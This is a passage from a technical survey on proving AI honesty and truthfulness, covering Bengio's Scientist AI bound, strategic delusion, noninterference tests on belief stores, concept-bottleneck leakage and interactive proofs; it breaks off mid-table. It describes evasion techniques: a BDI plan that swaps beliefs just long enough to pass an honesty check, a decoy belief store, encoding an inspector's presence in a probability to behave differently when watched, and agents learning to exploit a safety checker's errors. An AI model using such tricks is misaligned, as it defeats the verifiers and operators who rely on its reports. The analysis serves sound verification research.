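Training pushes Q towards the posterior determined by a prior and a dataset. Bengio and colleagues call Q honest if it is calibrated and non-strategic, meaning that its answers approximate the posterior and don't depend on the effects they would have. This test compares an answer with what the evidence supports rather than with an agent's stored beliefs, so it needs no mapping from activations to beliefs, although someone still has to show that Q interprets sentences as people do. As under the earlier definition, an honest answer can still be false, in this case because the records behind it are wrong.

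### Separating a claim from its truth

Language models learn from text in which people lie, guess and repeat each other. Scientist AI would use the same text, but only after a step called contextualization, which turns each item into a record that is true:

| Original text | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A thermometer's log: "20 °C" | The thermometer read 20 °C | Factual observation |
| A technician's note: "The tank is full" | A technician wrote on Monday that the tank is full | Communication act |
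| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Communication act |

Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as factual observations. Everything else is treated as a communication act with a source and a date, and Q has to infer whether the claim is true.

Suppose the tank is full half the time, and a technician writes "full" 90% of the time when it is full and 20% of the time when it isn't. After one such note, the probability that the tank is full is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. A second technician with the same error rates who checks independently and also writes "full" raises it to about 95%, but one who only copies the first note leaves it at 82%. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make the same point in *The Scientist AI* (2026) with the example of an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on the raw text would learn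 to repeat the sentence, while Q should mostly learn about the people who write it.

Users can then ask Q separately whether the tank is full and whether a technician would say it is. The human simulator from the diamond example gives the same answer to both questions.

Outside mathematics and science, though, nearly all records are communication acts, so Q would get little practice with factual questions. The design therefore requires Q to assign a probability to X itself whenever it explains why someone claimed X. Bengio and colleagues expect Q to learn the intended meaning of X because a single fact can explain many records, including measurements, translations and claims by unrelated people. A different meaning, such as "experts agree that X", would have to explain those records equally well.

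This argument is weakest where experts agree and nobody has measured anything, because the records then fit both meanings. Probes trained on labelled statements have a similar problem distinguishing "true" from "commonly believed". In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of such statements would drift. He suggested testing for this by comparing Q's interpretations with those of an ordinary language model.

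### Explanations that Q has to score

Q can answer directly or use a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for Q to score. Suppose the sensor reads "full" and Q's direct answer is that the tank is full with probability 0.9. The Explainer proposes "the sensor is jammed". Q gives this a probability of 0.2, and says the tank is full with probability 0.5 if the sensor is jammed and 0.9 if it isn't. Averaging gives

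0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

The direct answer and the average disagree, so at least one of Q's probabilities is wrong. Training penalises such inconsistencies. An auditor can also read the statements.

The Explainer doesn't have to be honest, because only Q's probabilities enter the calculation. If Q were perfectly coherent, averaging over any proposed statement would give the same result, so a useless proposal would only waste time. But a real network is never perfectly coherent, so the Explainer's choice of statements can affect the answer.

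### No reward for consequences

A predictor that influences the world can make its own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup, plays for Brazil and throws the game. If training rewarded Q for answers that proved correct after they were released, it could encourage similar behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing Q's answers. Developers can't reward Q for those consequences, and they can't choose between saved versions of Q by how accurate each was in use. They may put later observations into a new dataset for training a new predictor. Q can still predict consequences when asked, including those of its own answers.

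Consequence invariance, the formal version of this rule, is a symmetry requirement on training. If the prior can't distinguish two futures, training has to treat a predictor that favours one exactly as it treats the mirror-image predictor that favours the other. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line. Its chance of moving right equals Q's prediction whenever that prediction is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every prediction in that range is correct. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't stop Q from steering the marker.

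Let b(z) be the predicted chance of moving right from position z, minus 1/2. A predictor with the required symmetry satisfies

b(−z) = −b(z)

To steer the marker towards 10 from every point left of 10, b would have to be positive at both 5 and −5, which the equation forbids. The equation does allow b to be negative at 5 and positive at −5, as steering towards 0 requires. Consequence invariance therefore rules out some hidden goals but not all. It is also a requirement on the training process, and the trained network can still violate the symmetry through its own errors.

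A separate program, the scaffold, controls which answers users see. It queries Q for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". Withholding the answer is compatible with honesty, but it breaks the disclosure rule, which requires an agent to answer when asked.

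### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training starts from a random network and makes further random choices along the way, so different runs produce different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the harm check in place would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They prove that

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

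Both terms depend on the loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior and is zero only for the posterior. The proof groups predictors with similar losses into bands.

- R_shell describes the predictors before training. In each band, some share of the randomly initialised predictors is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these shares.
- C_bad describes the effect of training. It is a limit on how many times larger the dangerous share of any band can become.

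If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which shows why the bound holds when there are two bands.

| Band | Dangerous share before training | Largest share after training | Chance that training ends in this band | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
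| High loss | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.10 in a million |
| Low loss | 0.2 in a billion | 0.2 in a million | 90% | 0.18 in a million |

The total risk is at most 0.28 in a million. It is an average of the two shares after training, so it can't exceed the larger share, one in a million.

The proof needs little more than this averaging step, and the paper calls the theorem algebraic once one assumes that C_bad exists. If C_bad were one billion, the bound in the example would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway. The case for safety therefore depends on the size of the two terms.

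### Are the two terms small?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine using Q to check a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. Q would have to wrongly classify all 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

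The paper presents the 1% only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the share could be far larger. A network that has learned to underestimate gradual harm would misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and if 1% of the predictors in a band had this flaw, R_shell would be at least 1%. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors may not be rare if many predictors with similar losses make the same kind of harmful error.

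Bengio's example of the board game Go helps explain C_bad. Suppose one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win. A player who moves at random then wins with probability 10^−200. Yet Go programs win routinely, because training rewards them for winning. Behaviour that is extremely rare before training can therefore become common if training selects for it. The ban on rewarding consequences is meant to remove the reward that would select for dangerous predictors, so that any increase in them would have to come from an accidental correlation with something training does respond to.

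To look for such correlations, Bengio and colleagues suggest taking predictors with similar losses and testing whether the information that guides training, such as gradients, predicts which of them belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group. If it does, C_bad could be large. Researchers could also search a narrow band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

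Drawing random networks wouldn't be enough to measure R_shell either, because such networks almost never have a low loss. The bound compares a trained predictor only with the few random networks that are about as accurate, and an accurate network could do much more harm than a typical random one. This weakens an argument that Bengio made in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by extraordinary luck, and such networks can do very little.

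### What the paper proves and what it assumes

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior itself has the symmetry required by consequence invariance | Theorem |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Theorem, if C_bad exists |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Informal argument, no measurement |
| Developers can sort training text into facts and claims | Requirement, with no algorithm |
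| The training objective is lowest only at the posterior | Requirement |
| Q gets close to the posterior with enough computation | Assumption |
| Q interprets statements as people intend | Assumption, with informal arguments |
| With the exact posterior in place of Q, total risk stays acceptable | Assumption |

The accuracy results describe what happens as data and computation grow without limit. In one of them, unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare. For example, Q almost never gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. Those two probabilities differ by more than five percentage points, and the paper assumes that differences this large become vanishingly rare during training. The result therefore follows from the assumption that training works, and it doesn't establish how much computation is enough.

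The definition of "dangerous" also depends on the posterior's estimate of risk. If nothing in the dataset suggests that a chemical is toxic, a predictor that helps people release it might not count as dangerous.

The theorem concerns the training process and doesn't certify any particular network. If the bound is one in a million, at most about one training run in a million produces a dangerous predictor, but developers can't use the theorem to determine whether theirs did. A model checker, by contrast, gives a result for a specific program. Bengio and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their introduction that the predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. In the July 2026 version, they changed this to "is given no stake", which fits the theorem better because it describes the training.

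LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

### Hidden goals and unspoken beliefs

Even a network trained only to predict might develop an internal process that pursues a goal of its own, called an inner optimiser. This optimiser could answer nearly every question accurately and underestimate harm only where that served its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either appear in the Explainer's statements or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors. They argue that such a pattern would raise the loss and be rare.

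However, the loss might rise very little. The paper requires training to give safety questions a minimum share of the weight. Suppose that share is 10%, spread evenly over a million safety questions, and Q misjudges 100 of them. Those 100 questions carry only 0.001% of the total weight, so training would hardly push Q to correct its errors. The reply then works only if predictors that make exactly these errors are rare, so the argument again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

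Q might also contain information that it can't put into words or doesn't report. The authors concede that their design only partly solves this problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety because, with sufficient data and computation, Q's highly confident answers will be right even if it fails to report some information. The scaffold can then block an action unless Q is confident that the action is safe.

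Future harm is rarely certain, so the scaffold has to query its probability. "The posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false, even when nobody can know whether the harm will occur. This caution means the system will also block harmless actions whenever Q is uncertain.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Sometimes releasing an honest answer makes it wrong. Suppose Q has to predict whether the tank will overflow today, and the operator reacts to the probability q that the system releases. Bengio and colleagues require the released value to satisfy

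q = Q(y | x, the system releases q)

so that it is still Q's answer once its own effect is taken into account. How many values satisfy this equation depends on the operator:

| Operator's reaction | Chance of an overflow | Values that satisfy the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Slows the inflow more, the higher q is | 0.9 − 0.8q | 0.5 |
| Stops the inflow if q is at least 0.5 | 0.1 if q ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0.9 | None |
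| Panics and opens the wrong valve if q is at least 0.5 | 0.9 if q ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

When two values work, the scaffold chooses between them by a published rule, such as picking the one that makes harm less likely. This steers the outcome, but people can inspect the code that does it. When no value works, the paper's scaffold may release the one with the smallest mismatch. In the table that value is 0.5, which is still wrong by 0.4 because the operator reacts and the chance falls to 0.1. Any number the system releases in this case would differ from what Q predicts will happen after its release, so the only honest option is not to answer.

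All of this assumes that Q can accurately predict how people would react to answers it never gives. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

### From theory to a working system

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of their assumptions but report no experiments. One test would ask Q about the same claim in both forms, "X" and "someone claimed X", and check that its answers about X stay the same when the wording or language changes. They also suggest training an existing language model further on contextualized data. Such a model would not meet the theory's requirement that Q start from a random network, but it could show whether the method improves honesty. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for early prototypes "probably the math doesn't apply", though he expects them to be useful.

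*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post that predates the paper, argues that the design would suffer the same alignment failures as AI agents and that the method would fall short in both theory and practice. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics also expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late, because the most capable AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

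Bengio answers the second objection by proposing to start with a smaller predictor that checks the actions of other companies' agents, since predicting harm should take less computation than matching all of those agents' abilities. But an agent trained by trial and error might learn which harmful actions the predictor wrongly passes as safe. He accepts that a determined adversary can always get past an imperfect check, and he proposes training the agent and the check together so that the agent never learns to exploit the check's errors. The bound doesn't cover this case, because it concerns a predictor's own tendency to cause harm, not another system's attempts to fool it.

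## Does proven honesty make an agent's statements true?

An agent that is honest and undeluded is truthful, but most of the proofs described so far establish only honesty. Suppose a verifier has proved that the tank agent sends only messages that are in its belief base. An operator who trusts those messages can still form a false belief about the tank.

### A wrong belief behind an honest message

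If the gauge sticks at "full" while the tank is half empty, the honest agent reports a full tank. The verifier can rule this out only by assuming something about the gauge, as in the search-and-rescue proof, and the result holds only while that assumption is true.

The developer can add a second sensor and let the agent form a belief only when the two agree. Suppose each sensor has the error rates from the calibration example, and the tank is full half the time. With one sensor, 9.5% of the agent's "full" messages are false. With two independent sensors, 1.1% are. The agent reports less often, however, because the sensors disagree about 14% of the time and it then has no belief to report. The 1.1% figure does not hold if one fault can affect both sensors. For example, if a power cut freezes them both at "full", they will agree even when that reading is wrong.

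### Beliefs that change to suit the message

An agent that may state only what it believes, but gains from a false statement, can come to believe the falsehood and then state it honestly. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion.

It can arise in training without anyone planning it. Suppose the trainers give the tank agent 1 point for a message that keeps production running and subtract 5 points for a message that contradicts its belief base. When the sensor reads "full", the agent's options are:

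| Stored belief | Message | Production | Dishonesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | "Full" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | "Not full" | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Not full | "Not full" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training therefore favours an agent that stores "not full" whatever the sensor reads. The honesty penalty is part of the cause, because without it the agent could have earned the same point with an accurate belief base.

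A delusion is more expensive if the agent also needs the belief for its own decisions. If the agent controls the inlet and loses 100 points for every overflow, always storing "not full" is a bad policy. But Evans and colleagues point out that a developer could deliberately deploy a deluded system where its false beliefs mislead users and cause the system itself few problems. The delusion could also be temporary, if the developer or the agent itself can change beliefs on demand. In a BDI program, one plan is enough:

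```
+!report : { B full } ← remove(full); add(not_full); send(not_full);
                        remove(not_full); add(full)
```

The belief base contains "not full" when the agent sends the message, so a check at that moment passes. Immediately afterwards the base contains "full" again, and the agent can close the inlet in time.

The verifier can exclude this plan by also proving where the agent's beliefs come from, for example

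□(B not_full → last_reading = not_full)

The plan violates this formula as soon as it adds "not full". But the formula also rules out reasonable changes in belief. An agent that learned its gauge had jammed at "full" could not conclude from other evidence that the tank was half empty. The developer could allow more sources, such as technicians' notes, but each one adds another way for the agent to form a false belief.

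If training produces the update rule, the verifier may not be able to prove such a formula. Bengio and colleagues instead try to remove the incentive by banning rewards based on the consequences of answers. Evans and colleagues prefer to judge statements by whether they are true, so a sincerely believed falsehood still counts against the system. Someone then has to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues accept that every mechanism for doing this will make errors. They also worry that a government or company could take control of the mechanism and use it for propaganda.

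### A belief store that decides nothing

An honesty proof compares an agent's messages with whatever the programmer has labelled as beliefs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott ridiculed the habit of giving parts of AI programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, summarises the point: such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's advice to call the main loop "G0034" and then see whether anyone still thinks it implements some part of understanding.

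We can do the same with a belief base. Call it b, let h be another variable in the agent's memory, and compare two versions of the agent's decision step:

| Line | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m := b | m := b |
| 2 | if b = full, v := shut; otherwise v := open | if h = full, v := shut; otherwise v := open |
| 3 | send m; set the inlet to v | send m; set the inlet to v |

Both versions copy the message from b, so both pass the honesty check. But in version B, h could hold the latest sensor reading while another part of the program always sets b to "not full". The agent would then always report "not full", yet close the inlet whenever the tank filled up. The check treats b as the agent's belief, but h functions as the belief because the agent uses it to control the inlet.

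A two-run test can detect this. It requires any two runs with the same belief store but different hidden state to produce the same output:

output(b, h) = output(b, h′) for all b, h and h′

The output has to include actions as well as messages, because version B would pass a check of its messages alone. In computer security, this condition is called noninterference. *The Next 700 Relational Program Logics* (2019) defines it as the requirement that a program's public outputs not depend on its private inputs. Here the hidden state takes the place of the private inputs.

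The verifier can prove this using the method already mentioned for comparing runs, which combines two copies of the program. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) calls this method self-composition and traces it to papers from 2003 and 2004. For the tank agent, the two copies start with b₁ = b₂ and any values of h₁ and h₂. The verifier must show that they finish with m₁ = m₂ and v₁ = v₂.

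The proof for version A takes two steps. After line 1, m₁ = b₁ and m₂ = b₂, so the messages are equal. In line 2, both copies test the same value, so they take the same branch and v₁ = v₂. The second step fails for version B. If b₁ and b₂ are both "not full" but h₁ is "full" and h₂ is "not full", the first copy shuts the inlet and the second opens it.

Loops make such proofs harder because the two copies can get out of step. In an example from *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019), a program adds up a total in two consecutive loops. A secret number determines when it moves from the first loop to the second, but doesn't affect the final total. A verifier that runs one copy to the end before starting the other has to work out what the loops compute. It is easier to advance both copies together and pause one while the other moves between loops. The two totals then stay equal throughout,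 which is all the proof needs. Without a good alignment, the method can be impractical. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) quotes Terauchi and Aiken's finding that existing tools could not verify many realistic programs this way efficiently, or at all.

The test also rejects some programs that work as intended. A password checker fails because its answer has to depend on the secret password. A BDI agent fails if its output depends on its goals or its current step in a plan, which are stored outside the belief base. The verifier therefore has to list these exceptions and keep them equal in both runs. A developer could use any of them to hide a different belief about the tank from the test.

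A program can even pass the test by hiding information in the belief store. Suppose b is the probability that the tank is full, to four decimal places. The program could set b to 0.9001 when an inspector is present and 0.9002 otherwise, and behave differently in the two cases. It would still pass, because its output depends only on b. If b could only be "full", "not full" or "none", there would be much less room for such signals.

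### The two-run test in neural networks

Verifiers can prove two-run properties of small neural networks, and much of this work is about fairness. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as fair if people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, but are otherwise nearly identical always get the same classification. If we replace the sensitive attribute with the hidden state and the other inputs with the belief store, this definition becomes almost the two-run test. Any network that sorts continuous inputs into classes has borderline cases in which a tiny change alters the result, so the paper applies the requirement only when the network's confidence is above a threshold. It evaluates the method on four networks.

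*NNV3* (2026) reports a narrower check on census data. For 87% to 89% of the people tested, its verifier proved that changing only the sensitive attribute would not change the classification, taking under a second each on average. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the difference between corresponding neurons in the two copies, giving tighter results than bounding each copy separately. The paper tests this on 817 problems with standard small networks. The method never approves a network that violates the property, but it can fail to approve one that satisfies it.

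In the fairness checks, the sensitive attribute is a separate input. A network's beliefs are usually not separated from its other internal information, though some designs try to separate them. For example, a concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "black wings", and then uses them to predict an answer, such as a bird's species. The concepts resemble a belief store and can fail in the same two ways as the tank agent's.

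A concept can carry hidden information, as does the probability that signals an inspector's presence. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its concept "young" to help it predict "male". Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain that training makes each component predict its concept but doesn't stop the component from encoding other information. In the worst case, one component could encode the whole input. They propose penalising the extra information during training.

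A model can also predict an answer without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much extra information the concepts carried in four designs. The ideal score is zero, and one design, ECBM, came close, but that is because it predicts the answer directly from the image and not from its concepts.

Some developers build in a bypass like this on purpose, because their list of concepts is incomplete. A model with no concept for "scales" may be bad at recognising reptiles if it can use only its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some extra information is worth keeping, provided that the model still responds correctly when a person corrects its concepts. For a verifier, though, that information still reaches the output without going through the belief store. Closing the bypass makes the model less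 accurate, but the belief store then explains the output.

Language models usually have no labelled concepts, so researchers alter the models' activations instead, for example to test whether a model uses a supposed belief. This method resembles the two-run test but covers only the cases the researchers try.

The altered activations may also never occur in normal use. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but a researcher who combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed examples in which such states activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, yet the output still appears to confirm the researcher's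 hypothesis. Adding a training objective to the intervention method reduced departures from normal activations, some of which are harmless.

The belief mapping can also make the evidence worthless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use arbitrarily complex mappings, they can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, interventions on untrained language models with random weights gave 100% agreement with an algorithm for a language task. A vendor could use such a mapping to "confirm" that a random network runs the honest tank program. Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem, but researchers then have to assume that the network stores its beliefs linearly.

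### True statements that mislead

Suppose the operator asks at 3 pm whether there is room for a delivery, and the agent replies, "The tank was half empty at noon." This is true, and the agent believes it, but its belief base also contains a 2 pm reading showing a full tank. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls such misleading half-truths pragmatic distortion. Even a proof of truthfulness would not rule them out.

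Evans and colleagues suggest asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its previous answer misleading. They call this truthfulness amplification. A truthful agent can't answer no if its previous answer was misleading.

An agent that is required only to be honest needs a belief about the third party's judgement before it can answer. If its belief base contains nothing about this, it can stay silent and still be honest. The developer could add a model of how people interpret the agent's messages, but any errors in that model would give the agent false beliefs. For a tank agent, it is simpler to require every answer to include the latest reading and its time. This works only because the developer knows in advance what operators need to know.

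### Differences between the model and the deployed program

One common difference between the verified model and the running program is rounding. Suppose the agent adds three pieces of evidence, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and believes "full" if the total is greater than 0.6. In exact arithmetic the total is 0.6, so the agent doesn't believe "full". In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the result depends on the order:

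| Calculation | Result | Greater than 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.6 | No |
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.6000000000000001 | Yes |

If the belief update uses the first order and the reporting code uses the second, the agent sends "full" without believing it. This error would not show up in a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

Rounding errors in neural networks can be large enough to invalidate many safety proofs, according to Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They give the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks, which divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls when x rises, but it can fall in 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and a slightly larger input gives about 0.9374999.

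One remedy is to verify the code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the pieces and a wrong answer for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, although newer versions have generally improved.

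BDI programs are easier to verify because tools like AJPF can check the code that will run. Dennis and colleagues warn that a model of the whole system and its surroundings can hide assumptions even from the people who built it. This is one reason they state such assumptions as separate formulas, as in the rescue example. Engineers can then test those formulas on the real equipment, but must repeat the work whenever they change the equipment or the program.

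### When no part disbelieves the message

A system can mislead even when each of its parts is honest. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely says something that other employees know to be false. Suppose the tank system has a camera module that stores "not full" and a reporting module that relies on the gauge and stores "full". The reporting module honestly sends "full", because it believes this, even though the camera module has stored the opposite.

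A stricter specification could forbid a message if any part of the system believes its negation. That would block this message, but it could miss a conflict when the relevant beliefs are spread across several parts. Suppose one module stores "if the alarm is off, the tank is not full", and another stores "the alarm is off". Neither module believes that the tank is not full, but their beliefs together imply it.

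To detect this, the verifier has to combine all the belief bases and check what follows from them. This can take exponential time and requires access to every module, including other vendors' modules. It may also be unclear which modules belong to the system. Evans and colleagues would instead hold the company that built most of the system responsible if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood. This avoids having to decide which part believed what, but it assigns blame afterwards instead of proving anything in advance.

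### Adding up the errors

If an agent's belief is true, its message matches the belief, and its words express the message correctly, then its statement is true. A false statement therefore requires an error in at least one of these steps. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, says that the chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

P(false statement) ≤ P(false belief) + P(message doesn't match belief) + P(wrong words)

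If at most 2% of the agent's assertions rest on a false belief, none contradict its beliefs, and at most 1% are mistranslated into words, then at most 3% of its assertions are false. This holds even if the errors tend to occur together. The true figure may be lower, because one assertion can contain both errors, and occasionally they cancel out.

Proving honesty removes the middle term, which is the share of messages that don't match the agent's beliefs. If the developer knew only that this share was at most 5%, the bound would be 8% instead of 3%. To lower the bound below 3%, the developer has to improve the agent's beliefs or its translations.

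The 2% is a share of assertions, not of beliefs. An agent with few false beliefs could still assert only the false ones, much as an agent could exploit a probe's few errors. Strategic delusion raises the share of assertions that rest on false beliefs, so the middle term can fall to zero without reducing the number of false statements.

If the deployed program can depart from the verified model, the bound needs another term for those cases. A limit of 0.5% on them would raise the bound to 3.5%. The bound doesn't count statements that are true but misleading, so an agent could mislead the operator every day and still have a bound of 0%. The bound still holds if the agent has a decoy store, provided that the 2% describes the entries in that store. If those entries are accurate, the agent's messages will be too, even if a different variable controls the inlet.

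## Can truthfulness be verified from behaviour without looking inside?

Unlike honesty, truthfulness can be checked without a belief mapping. Two programs that send identical messages but store opposite beliefs are equally truthful.

Evans and colleagues argue for judging an AI system's statements rather than its beliefs, in large part because a statement can be checked without knowing how the system works inside. They doubt that anyone will be able to establish the honesty of an arbitrary AI system, because a developer who wanted to avoid the check could build one that nobody can interpret.

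### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a ban on negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system should have been able to recognise this. They don't propose banning all false statements because that would penalise agents for mistakes they could not have avoided. An evaluator first decides how likely a statement is to be false, using everything now known, and then decides whether an AI system could have recognised the problem with the information available at the time.

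One way to judge whether a false claim is negligent is to put similar AI systems in the same situation. Suppose an AI sales agent says that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only the part called UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all similar systems would have said something more accurate, or "I don't know". The agent's own abilities don't count, because otherwise a company could excuse falsehoods by deploying a system that seems weak.

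Here is how the standard applies to the tank agent:

| Situation | Message | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge works and reads "full" | "Not full" | Negligent, because other agents with this reading would say "full" |
| The gauge has jammed at "full" over a half-empty tank, and nobody knows | "Full" | False but not negligent |
| The same, but the agent has a technician's note about the jam | "Full" | Negligent if other agents would have used the note |
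| The gauge has jammed at "full" over a half-empty tank | "Not full" | True, so acceptable |

The evaluator doesn't need to see the belief base in any of these cases. In the last row, the faulty agent contradicts its own belief and passes anyway.

Judging statements by their truth still requires someone to decide what is true. On questions that divide experts, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues would penalise only overconfident claims. They would even let an AI say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost all scientists disagree. They also want evaluators to treat many verdicts as provisional and keep reviewing them.

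Truthfulness is harder to verify when the AI understands a topic better than its evaluators do. If they penalise every claim they can't verify, users lose the AI's knowledge, but if they accept such claims, the AI can lie freely.

### Answers that come with a proof

Evaluators can check a system more capable than themselves if it has to prove its answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and convinces a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is an ordinary program, written by hand for one type of question.

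In their experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. Suppose the numbers are 84 and 30, and the model answers 6. One possible proof consists of the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, it could not have found a proof, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

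Some claims are easier to check by asking unpredictable questions. Suppose a model with a camera claims that two pens have different colours, and a colour-blind person wants to check this. She holds the pens behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The model can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if the pens look identical it can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. This is an interactive proof, a method that computer scientists introduced in the 1980s.

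A verifier in such a system has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** for every question, some prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** for every question, no prover can convince the verifier of a wrong answer with a probability above a small limit, *s*.

Soundness holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works. It also applies to each question separately. A model that answers 90% of algebra questions correctly may still be wrong about the one a student has just asked, but the verifier would almost certainly reject a wrong answer.

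The rate at which the model proves its answers, by contrast, is only an average across questions. If the model convinces the verifier on 95% of questions and *s* is 1%, at least 94% of its answers are correct. On the other 5% of questions, the user gets no verified answer.

Training can reward a model whenever the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues report that developers have since widely adopted a version of this method for large language models.

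Later work changes who does the checking or how much computation the prover needs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, which could help where nobody can write one by hand, but someone then has to show that the trained verifier is sound. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier who may make mistakes. The pen test, for example, fails if the verifier's face reveals the swap. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies doubly-efficient interactive proofs to AI safety. In these proofs, an honest prover needs only a realistic amount of computation, and the verifier needs much less.

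Interactive proofs exist for any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the question has to determine the correct answer, as the numbers 84 and 30 determine their greatest common divisor. The answer to "Is the tank full?" depends on the tank. An agent could send exactly the same messages about a half-empty tank, so no exchange of messages alone can prove the agent's answer.

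### Machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, a single proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, can check proofs about many subjects. Formal proofs can be very hard to find but are quick to check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) reports that a checker for a similar system, MetaMath, takes only 300 lines of code. An AI can't get a false theorem past a correct checker, however intelligent it is and whatever it believes about the theorem.

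The checker verifies the formal statement, which may differ from the sentence that announces it. Suppose an AI announces a proof of a famous open problem, that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. If the formal version mistakenly requires only that *p* + 2 be odd, the theorem is easy to prove and the checker will accept the proof, but the announced claim remains unproved. A person therefore has to read the formal statement, though not the proof, which may be thousands of lines long.

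Much AI-generated mathematics still lacks this kind of check. When OpenAI released a collection of results in October 2026, only some had been formalised. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the proofs themselves.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want comparable guarantees for systems that act in the physical world. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. It has three components:

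| Component | Purpose | Example for the tank agent |
|---|---|---|
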